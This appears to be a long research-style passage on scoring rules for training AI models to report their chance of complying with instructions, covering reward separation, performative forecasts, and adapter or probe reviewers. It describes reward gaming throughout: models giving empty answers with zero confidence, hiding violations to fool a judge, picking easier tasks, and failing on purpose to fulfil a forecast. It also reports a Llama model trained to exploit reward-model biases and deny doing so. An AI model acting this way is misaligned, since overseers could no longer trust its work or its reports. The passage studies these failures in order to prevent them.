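Training with the Brier score alone did much more damage. When the MIT researchers applied it to the whole response of a model already trained for accuracy, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0% when they used reward separation, which updates only the analysis and the confidence.

Even w = 1 gives the model little reason to attempt very hard tasks. An attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.01, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone. This may explain why training at w = 1 barely changed the share of hard questions that Qwen3-4B declined (27% before, 25% after). At w = 1.5 the same attempt would have an expected reward of 0.06, so a developer who wants the model to attempt hard tasks should probably choose a weight somewhat above the minimum.

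### Scoring rules that never reward harm

Forecasting markets have a version of this problem. If a company runs a market on whether it will release a product successfully, an employee who has bet on failure can profit from sabotage. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to harm the principal, the party that wants the forecast. They characterize all the proper scoring rules with this property.

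For a yes-or-no event such as compliance, G, the expected score for an honest report, must never fall as the chance of compliance rises. This ensures that a model can't raise its expected score by becoming less likely to comply. If G fell anywhere, a model could lower its chance of complying, report the lower chance honestly and expect a higher score.

Adding a reward of w for compliance adds the straight line wc to G. This tilts the Brier score's bowl without changing its curvature, so the penalty for a misreport is still (r − c)². At w = 1 the tilted curve is

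G(c) = −c(1 − c) + c = c².

The tangent construction turns this curve into a score of r² + (1 − r)·2r = 2r − r² if the answer complied and r² − r·2r = −r² if it did not. These are the two values of RLCR's combined reward, 2ry − r², so the reward is strictly proper and its expected value rises steadily from 0 at c = 0 to 1 at c = 1.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such rules as a sale of shares in the principal's project. Here a share would pay 1 if the answer complies. At w = 1, reporting r amounts to buying 2r shares for a total of r². The share price rises from 0 to r over that purchase, so the model buys until the price equals its belief c.

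Under the Brier score alone, a model that reports a probability r of compliance scores 2r − 1 more if its answer complies than if it fails. This difference is negative for any report below 0.5, so the model then scores higher if the answer fails. Adding a reward of w for compliance raises the difference to 2r + w − 1, which can't be negative when w is 1 or more.

Shi and colleagues also show that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without this property. An example suggests why. Suppose several reviewers revise a compliance estimate in turn, and each is rewarded by the resulting improvement in the Brier score. A reviewer who lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.3 gains 0.72 if the answer fails and loses 0.48 if it complies. If that reviewer could also spoil the answer, removing the motive to do so would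 take a bonus of at least 1.2 for compliance, and every reviewer would need a bonus of this kind. Without the bonuses, the total reward is only the improvement from the first estimate to the last, which is at most 1.

Rewards in training aren't money, so the extra payment matters less there. But a large w makes calibration a small part of the total reward.

The example also shows a weakness in scoring a model by its improvement over a separate classifier, a method that otherwise discourages the model from hiding doubtful requirements. If the classifier reports b, the model's expected reward for an honest report is (b − c)². A certain violation that the classifier gives a 0.9 probability of compliance therefore receives a reward of 0.81, while certain compliance with the same rating gets 0.01. If training applies this reward to the answer, it encourages violations that the classifier will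 miss, and the developer needs w = 2 to rule out every such case. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that zero-sum competition between forecasters can remove their incentive to influence the action. The formula is consistent with this when the classifier is as well informed as the model, because b then equals c and all conduct gets zero reward, but a classifier that knows less doesn't offer this protection.

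### Several requirements at once

Raising w to 1 solves the problem for one requirement but not for a list of them. Suppose a model can try to satisfy two equally important requirements, with chances of 0.5 and 0.6, or abandon one and be certain of satisfying the other. Trying for both satisfies 1.1 requirements on average, and abandoning one satisfies 1. But at w = 1, trying for both scores an average of 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61, while abandoning one scores 1. An honest model would therefore choose the worse answer and correctly report probabilities of 0 and 1.

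A weight of 5 for each requirement reverses this choice, because the attempt then scores 5.01 and the safe option scores 5. But if the chances were 0.5 and 0.51, the safe option would still score higher.

This follows from a general limit. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and a principal who follows the recommendation. They prove that if the score never favors a bad recommendation, it can strictly reward the expert only for predicting the action's expected utility, not for predicting other details of the outcome. Any extra reward for predicting those details makes predictable actions more attractive. With the ordinary Brier score, for instance, the expert would prefer a bad action with a certain outcome to the best action if the best action had many equally likely outcomes.

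This limit does not apply to a single compliance estimate, because the probability of complying equals the expected utility if compliance is worth 1 and violation 0. For a list of requirements, the developer can ask for the expected number satisfied, weighted by importance if necessary, but the reader then doesn't see a separate probability for each one. The conflict arises only if the score affects the answer, so a confession with twenty separate estimates can still have a Brier score for each, as long as those scores are used to train only the confession.

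### Paying for compliance also pays for fooling the judge

Under the Brier score alone, a model that is certain it violated its instructions and says so scores 0, the same as a model that is certain it complied and says so. With w = 1, the first model still scores 0 but the second scores 1, so a model that violated its instructions can now gain by appearing to have complied.

Suppose a violation has probability q of passing the judge, and an honest admission would expose it. If the model stays quiet and reports q as the answer's probability of passing, its expected reward is q(q + w − 1). If it admits the violation and reports 0, its reward is 0. In the chef's letter, the false word counts pass 95% of the time, so the expected reward for staying quiet is −0.05 at w = 0, 0.43 at w = 0.5 and 0.90 at w = 1.

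The judge's verdict is the only label, so the same formula applies to an honest attempt and a hidden violation. Either is worthwhile for the model if its chance of passing the judge is above 1 − w. No choice of w can therefore encourage an honest attempt with a 30% chance while discouraging a deception with the same chance. Setting w = 1 makes every honest attempt worthwhile, but it also makes every deception with any chance of passing worthwhile.

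The developer can improve the judge, which lowers q without lowering the chance of honest success. Alternatively, the developer can use reward separation, which rewards compliance only through the main answer's reward. A model that fooled the judge in its main answer then loses no reward by admitting it afterward.

### Forms of hedging

People might describe several different things a model does as hedging, and a proper score rewards only some of them.

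A model that believes 0.9 and reports 0.5 loses 0.16 under the Brier score, whatever w is, so the score never rewards understating confidence in a finished answer. Training can still produce underconfidence by accident. In some of Tan and colleagues' training runs, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence settled near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one response, the model explained that a source directly supported its answer, then gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. They think the model had misread the scale as running from 0 to 10 and that training had reinforced the mistake. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs.

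The score can reward a vague or partial attempt, depending on how the judge labels it. Suppose a model can either meet half of a requirement with certainty or try to meet all of it, with a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of meeting none. If the judge labels half compliance 0.5 and the developer adds a reward of w times the label, the expected score is 0.5w for the partial attempt and 0.5w − 0.25 for the full attempt. The partial attempt therefore scores higher at every w. At w = 1, the full attempt would score higher only if its chance of success were above 71%. Labeling partial compliance as a violation removes this advantage, but a model could still cut a "short" summary to 40 words so that every reader will accept it as short, even if a useful summary needed 150. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a calibration reward makes answers vaguer or thinner. The models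 that Tan and colleagues trained mostly declined to answer at all.

**Choosing easier work.** If the model can choose its task, the Brier score favors the one with the more certain result. Suppose an easy task is worth 1 and sure to succeed, while a hard one is worth 2 and has a 60% chance of success. The hard task has the higher expected value, 1.2. But if the reward is the value of a completed task plus the Brier score, the expected reward is 1.2 − 0.24 = 0.96 for the hard task and 1 for the easy one.

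A principal-aligned rule corrects this. The model reports the expected value m and receives a reward of 2mv − m², where v is the value it actually delivers. The average reward for an honest report is m², which is 1.44 for the hard task and 1 for the easy one. The developer can still recover the probability by dividing the reported 1.2 by the task's value of 2. This kind of task choice seems to be untested in models trained with a calibration reward.

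A model can forecast failure and then make the forecast true only if it gives the forecast before the work is finished. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) analyzes a worker and a manager whose company wants to know how long a task will take. If the company scores the manager by the squared error of the forecast and pays the worker more for a longer forecast, the two can agree on a padded forecast and the worker can slow down to match it. The paper shows that the score must be proper and that finishing sooner must never lower the worker's score or the pair's combined score, whatever the forecast.

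The same test applies to compliance. After forecasting r, the model earns 2r + w − 1 more by complying than by failing, which is the number of shares it holds. At w = 0.5, a model that has forecast 0.1 gains 0.3 by deliberately failing. At w = 1, it gains 0.2 by complying, but a model that has forecast 0 gains nothing either way. So if complying takes effort, a model with a low forecast can still give up at w = 1. At w = 1.5, it gains at least 0.5 by complying, whatever its forecast.

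Trained models have deliberately failed by answering "Unknown" and then reporting a confidence of 0. Because they stated their confidence after answering, it remains only a theoretical risk that a model would sabotage its work to fulfil a forecast it had already made. In Hathidara's live training, an agent forecast its success at every step and task success did not fall, which is slightly reassuring.

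## When the report changes the behaviour it describes

Writing down a forecast can change a model's later behaviour, even if the model has no plan to make the forecast come true. Such a forecast is performative, meaning it changes the probability of the event it forecasts. For example, a newspaper's prediction of a bank run may lead customers to withdraw their money.

Before starting a task, an agent might estimate its chance of following a policy, then work differently because of that estimate. An estimate made partway through a long task stays in the agent's context, the text it reads before each new step, so it can affect the remaining steps. Training a model to give better estimates also changes the weights that produce its behaviour.

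A confession written after the answer is finished avoids the first two problems, because it cannot change that answer. But if the confession stays in the context as the conversation continues, it can influence the next answer.

Reporting a probability could lower or raise the agent's chance of complying. After writing that it is 90% likely to comply, an agent might check its work less, or it might continue in a way that fits the high figure.

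### Fixed points

Let f(r) be the probability that the model complies if it reports r. For a finished answer, f(r) is the same for every r. For a performative estimate, f(r) varies with r, and a report is accurate only if it is a fixed point, meaning that r = f(r). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, because a fixed point still matches the forecaster's belief after the forecast has had its effect.

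Suppose the probability of compliance after a report of r is f(r) = 0.56 + 0.2r, so raising the report by 10 percentage points raises the probability of compliance by 2 points. The fixed point is 0.7, since 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.7.

Let f(p) be the probability that the agent complies after reporting p. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, where the report is accurate, and if its slope also stays below 1, it has exactly one. If f jumps at a threshold, it may have none. Suppose a developer assigns a helper whenever the report is below 0.8, and the agent complies 95% of the time with help and 60% without. Any report below 0.8 then makes the probability of compliance 0.95, and any other report makes it 0.6, so no report is accurate.

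There can also be several fixed points. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each be accurate if made. The forecaster's average Brier score would be −0.09 at 10% or 90% and −0.24 at 60%. An agent's estimates of its own compliance might work similarly if a low estimate led it to give up and a high one led it to persist. Reports of 10% and 90% would then score equally well, and both would pass a calibration test.

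### Why the best-scoring report is usually inaccurate

The expected Brier score for a performative report is

−(r − f(r))² − f(r)(1 − f(r)).

The second term, which reflects the uncertainty of the outcome, is no longer fixed. The model can improve it by giving a report that makes the outcome more predictable.

In the example, suppose the model reports 0.71 instead of 0.7. The chance of compliance rises to 0.702, so the report is off by 0.008, which lowers the expected score by about 0.00006. But the second term rises from −0.2100 to −0.2092, a gain more than ten times as large. The expected score is highest when the model reports about 0.767. The chance of compliance is then 0.713, and the expected score is −0.2073, compared with −0.21 at the fixed point.

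For any smooth proper score, the expected score stops rising where

r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r).

The best report between 0 and 1 is therefore accurate only if a small change in it has no effect on compliance or if G, the convex function behind the score, is flat at that point. For the Brier score, G is flat only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the report's influence on compliance varies, the best report between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

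The worked example comes from a model in Chan (2022), *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, in which the true probability moves part of the way toward the forecast. Under any strictly proper score, the forecaster then gains by exaggerating upward if the original probability is above 0.5 and downward if it is below.

In Chan's other model, an extreme forecast moves the probability toward 0.5, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems certain to win. An agent that checks its work less after a confident estimate might behave somewhat like this. If the original probability is 0.7, the report with the best expected Brier score is about 0.65, but the resulting probability is 0.68. The same scoring rule can therefore reward overstatement or understatement, depending on how the estimate affects behaviour.

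### How large the error can be

Let L be the steepest slope of f. Under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error of the best report is

|r − f(r)| ≤ L × |r − 0.5|.

In the example, the right side is 0.2 × 0.267, or 0.053, which is exactly the error. Since r is between 0 and 1, it is at most 0.5 away from 0.5, so the error is at most L/2. If L is below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most the right side divided by 1 − L. In the example this gives 0.067, which is again the exact distance.

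Under the log score, the error is at most about 0.22L. The best report in the example is 0.752, when the chance of compliance is 0.710.

The choice of score matters more for a model that usually complies. Suppose the slope is still 0.2 but the fixed point is 0.95. The best report under the Brier score is then 1, although 4% of the answers will be violations. With this slope, the best Brier report is 1 for every fixed point above 0.875, so a reviewer couldn't tell a 90% chance of compliance from a 99% chance. Under the log score, the best report is 0.973, and the chance of compliance is then 0.955.

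Adding a reward of 1 for compliance removes the incentive to fail on purpose but makes the exaggeration worse. In the original example, the best report rises to 0.933 and the chance of compliance to 0.747. A developer might welcome the extra compliance, but the report is now 19 percentage points too high.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to measure typical errors. With two outcomes and a linear f, the worst-case error matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5, where it reaches 25 percentage points. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random ways a forecast could affect the world and obtained results for 948. The straight-line distance between the five probabilities in the best report and the five that resulted averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. This distance combines the errors in all five probabilities.

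The simulated forecasts had a strong influence. The regression line through the results implies an average slope of about 0.56. No one appears to have measured this slope for a language model's compliance estimates, so we can't tell from the simulations how large the errors would be in practice.

A developer could measure the report's effect on behaviour by inserting different estimates into the same unfinished transcript and letting the agent continue. In the worked example, inserting 0.5 and 0.9 would produce compliance rates of 66% and 74%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 500 runs with each estimate.

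### A better score for two outcomes

The error depends on the ratio G′/G″, so a developer can reduce it by choosing a G that keeps this ratio small everywhere. If G(r) = e^(Kr)/K, the ratio is 1/K at every report, and the error is at most L/K. With L = 0.2 and K = 20, this limit is one percentage point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no event with a known limit on the slope, such exponential scores can make the error as small as desired.

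The table compares this score with the others, using the same slope of 0.2.

| Score | Best report when the fixed point is 0.70 | Actual chance | Best report when the fixed point is 0.95 | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.767 | 0.713 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Brier plus 1 for compliance | 0.933 | 0.747 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Log | 0.752 | 0.710 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| Exponential, K = 20 | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.963 | 0.953 |

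But the exponential score penalizes errors very unevenly. With K = 20, a small misreport near 0.9 is penalized about 3,000 times as much as an equally small one near 0.5. Training on this score would therefore do little to correct a model's mid-range estimates, and a few confident mistakes could dominate an update. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that keeps the error this small has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The score might still be usable if nearly all estimates are above 0.9, where the penalties differ by a factor of only about seven.

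With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given limit on its slope. When influence is weak, the smallest error a developer can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the slope. In the proof, the forecaster can shift its report among combinations of probabilities that have the same value of G, while the actual probabilities respond by moving in a direction that raises G. This isn't possible when the report is a single probability.

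This limit applies if the developer adds a label for partial compliance. Splitting a task into separate yes-or-no requirements may not avoid it either. If the estimate for one requirement affects how the agent handles another, the exponential score no longer guarantees a small error.

### Audits and repeated runs

Chan considers auditing the forecaster and penalizing the gap between its report and the original probability. In the worked example, a squared penalty with the same weight as the Brier score would lower the best report from 0.767 to 0.725. A heavier penalty would bring it closer to 0.7, but no finite penalty would make it exact. Giving the forecaster a fixed reward and relying only on the audit would make the best report exactly 0.7, because the forecaster would then gain nothing by changing the outcome.

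But the auditor must know something about the original probability, which is what the developer wanted to learn. Chan also leaves open how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose estimating the forecast's error from repeated outcomes. Their method suits AI agents, because a developer can restart an agent from the same point. Suppose the agent reports r, and the developer runs the rest of the task twice from there, with results y₁ and y₂. For two runs, their estimate leads to the score

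−(r − y₁)(r − y₂).

If both runs comply, the score is −(1 − r)². If neither does, it is −r², and if only one does, it is r(1 − r). When the runs are independent, the average is −(r − f(r))². This no longer includes a term for the uncertainty of the outcome, so the model gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, and only fixed points reach the maximum average of 0.

This score needs two runs for every report but isn't much noisier than the Brier score. For an honest report of 0.7, its variance is 0.044, compared with 0.034 for the Brier score. It doesn't favour one fixed point over another. It also shouldn't be used to train the agent on the rest of the task, because an agent that had forecast a low chance of compliance could then score better by complying less often.

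### Conditional forecasts

Another approach is to ask what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. In the helper example, "95% with help and 60% without" is accurate whatever the developer does, although no single estimate is. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only which variables influence which, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

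This works well when the estimate affects compliance only through a reviewer's decision, but less well when the agent reads its own estimate and continues, because the condition would then have to describe the agent's later reasoning.

An ordinary proper score may not reward an accurate conditional forecast, even when one exists. Suppose an agent can follow one of two plans, with a 50% chance of compliance under the first and 25% under the second, and the developer picks the plan with the higher estimate. If the agent reports both chances honestly, the developer picks the first plan and the agent's expected Brier score is −0.25. If it instead reports 20% for the first plan, the developer picks the second and the agent's expected score rises to −0.19. Nobody follows the first plan, so the false estimate is never tested. Boeken and colleagues, who adapt this example from Othman and Sandholm,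 prove that ordinary proper scores can't guarantee accurate conditional forecasts when the forecast may affect the choice in any way.

One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for the value of the outcome and add a small proper score for accuracy. The accuracy score must be smaller than the difference in value between the plans, so that it can't make the worse plan more attractive. With one yes-or-no requirement, the Brier score plus 1 for compliance works in this example. The agent's expected score is 0.25 if it reports honestly and 0.06 if it steers the developer to the worse plan.

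### Training with the outcome held fixed

The exaggerated reports above are best for a model that gets credit for its report's effect on the outcome. Training can instead hold the observed outcome fixed and compare reports only by how they would have scored against it.

For the Brier score, an update that holds the outcome fixed moves the report in proportion to 2(f(r) − r) on average, which is zero only at a fixed point, where f(r) = r. An update that also counts the report's effect on the outcome adds f′(r)(2r − 1) to that expression. At r = 0.7 in the worked example, the first update leaves the report unchanged on average, while the second pushes it upward.

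A simple version is to retrain the model repeatedly on the results of its latest reports. If it starts by reporting 0.9, it complies 74% of the time. It then learns to report 0.74, which leads to 70.8% compliance, and the next report leads to 70.2%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this process always converges if the slope of f is below 1. If there are several fixed points, the one it reaches depends on the model's first report, not on which has the highest score.

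The training method determines which of these updates the model gets. ConfTuner's loss compares every number the model might output with the same observed outcome, so it moves the report toward the fixed point of 0.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares whole attempts, each with its own report and outcome. The model complies slightly more often in attempts with higher reports, and training rewards those reports for the extra compliance, which moves the report toward 0.767.

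A developer using reinforcement learning could instead sample several estimates at the same point in a task, let the agent continue from only one, and score the others against the outcome, which they did not affect. Oesterheld and colleagues point to a related technique, decoupled approval, which samples the actions an agent takes separately from the actions that are evaluated. Neither method appears to have been tested on compliance estimates.

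Reward separation has the same effect without any of this, because the answer is finished before the model writes its confession. In one training step, all the confessions about an answer share a label, and none of them can change it. Ordinary reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reporting c, its belief that the answer complied. If the confession can sway the judge's verdict, however, the report becomes performative again.

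### What shared weights can still change

Rewarding confessions separately from answers doesn't stop training on confessions from changing later answers, because the same weights produce both. For example, an update that makes the model better at recognizing broken word limits might also make it keep to word limits more often. It could just as easily make the model worse at an unrelated task.

These changes are side effects, because the update contains no term that rewards the model for making its next answers easier to predict. They can still make the estimates wrong, as in *Strangers to Themselves*, where fine-tuning models to predict their behavior also changed that behavior. If each round of training changes compliance only a little, estimates trained on fresh labels can catch up over successive rounds.

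The evidence so far suggests the side effects are small. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained only the stated confidence, accuracy barely changed. But they tested short factual answers, and a small average change could hide larger ones on particular instructions.

Selection between training runs can bring back the incentive that reward separation removes. If a developer trains several models and keeps the one with the best Brier score on its own new answers, the choice favors models that behave predictably, including those that predictably violate their instructions. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same problem with an automated search over training settings. Hudson adds that a model might learn to choose forecasts by searching for the highest expected score, or might learn from historical data and start influencing outcomes only after deployment. Comparing the models' estimates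 on a common set of finished answers would avoid the selection problem.

### Networks that became simpler by predicting themselves

There is direct evidence that a network can change itself to become easier to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. Some of the networks also had to predict the activations in their own hidden layers. The extra loss was proportional to

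(â − a)²,

where a is the actual activation and â is the network's prediction. Both depend on the network's weights, so training could reduce the loss by improving the prediction or by making the activation easier to predict.

The self-predicting networks became simpler on two measures. Their final-layer weights were more tightly clustered, and by one estimate they effectively used fewer parameters. Emphasizing self-prediction more in training usually strengthened the effect.

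Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, but rose slightly on film reviews. In the digit task, networks of the two smallest sizes stopped learning to classify well at the highest self-prediction weights.

The result shows what can happen when training is able to change both the prediction and its target. Training a model's answer and confidence together also allows this, and some models trained that way learned to answer "Unknown". In confession training, the target is a judge's verdict on finished text, which the update treats as fixed.

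Premakumar and colleagues measured the complexity of the networks' weights, not the variety of their behaviour, so the experiment doesn't imply that confession training would make a language model's behaviour simpler. They also compared the self-predicting networks only with networks that had no extra task, so learning any second task may have caused some of the simplification. They suggest that the same principle may apply to more complex systems, but acknowledge that their tasks were simple.

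A developer could look for a similar effect in a language model by tracking, after each round of confession training, how often the model complies and how much its answers to the same request vary.

### A separate forecaster

The most complete way to prevent training on the report from changing the behaviour is to have a separate model make the estimate. Training that model doesn't change the acting model's weights, and if the acting model never sees the estimate, the estimate can't affect its work through the context either. The estimate can still affect the outcome if a developer or reviewer acts on it.

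The forecaster loses direct access to the acting model's activations, but this may not matter much for predicting general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted their own behavior worse than an outside model given the same record, and no better from their own records than from another model's.

The loss could be greater for a single answer. If a model invented a plausible figure, its activations might contain some sign of this that isn't visible in the text.

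### Separate weights in the same model

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, try to keep that access without letting the reviewer's training affect the main model. They put the reviewer into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer, so training it can't change the answers, whereas confession training can. The developer then switches the adapter on, asks for a review, and removes the review from the conversation before the next turn.

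Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward model and to deny doing so. Half of the answers they reviewed showed this behavior.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The audited model without an adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
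| Adapter reads the answer and writes the review | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter writes the review only, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| Adapter writes the review only, trained on the audited model's answers | 96.6% | 78.0% |

The reviews often named the invented bias that the model had exploited, which suggests that the adapter drew on knowledge inside the model. But the comparison with ordinary Llama probably overstates the benefit of that access, because ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. A fairer comparison would train an adapter on ordinary Llama to review the same answers.

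The best version has to process the whole answer again with the adapter on, so it doesn't read exactly the activations that produced the answer. The versions in the last two rows do read those activations, and they need less computation because they can reuse stored results. But their overall accuracy was 85% and 87%, compared with 96% for the best version.

Dietz and colleagues trained each configuration once, and most of their measurements come from this one audited model. In other tests, the reviewer was very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless it had trained on such cases. It also sometimes described a violation correctly and then passed the answer. The reviewer gives a pass or fail, so a developer would have to add a probability and train it with a proper scoring rule. The adapter would also need retraining, or at least retesting, after each update to the main model.

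A linear probe on the activations takes less compute as a reviewer than the adapter does, and it also leaves the main model unchanged. In a test on Qwen3-14B, a probe classified 81.0% of cases correctly on topics left out of training, compared with 90.6% for the adapter. The probe also outputs a verdict without an explanation.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's zero-sum method lets forecasts affect the outcome, but forecasters gain nothing by influencing it. Each of two forecasters receives its own proper score minus the other's. Making the outcome more predictable raises both scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change.

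Suppose two forecasters estimate compliance in the worked example and the agent sees the average of their reports. If both report 0.767, the chance of compliance is 0.713. One of them can gain by lowering its report to 0.7, because that report is much closer to the actual chance of compliance than its rival's. If both report 0.7, neither can gain by changing its report.

Hudson's main theorem is about two forecasters who predict the outcomes of several possible actions. If they have the same information and the decision-maker believes the more favorable forecast for each action, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and both forecasts about that action are honest. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this.

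Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately credited forecasts for their effect on the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the forecaster steered the decision-maker toward predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Accuracy and results both kept improving when zero-sum scoring was used. Applying it to a forecaster that had already learned to steer decisions reduced the steering.

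The method needs a second forecaster that knows as much as the first, because a better-informed forecaster can gain by steering toward outcomes where its advantage is largest. Two copies of one model have similar knowledge, but if they always make the same forecast, the updates are almost identical to those from holding the outcome fixed. For a confession about a finished answer, zero-sum scoring has no benefit beyond reward separation, because the confession can't change the rival's score.
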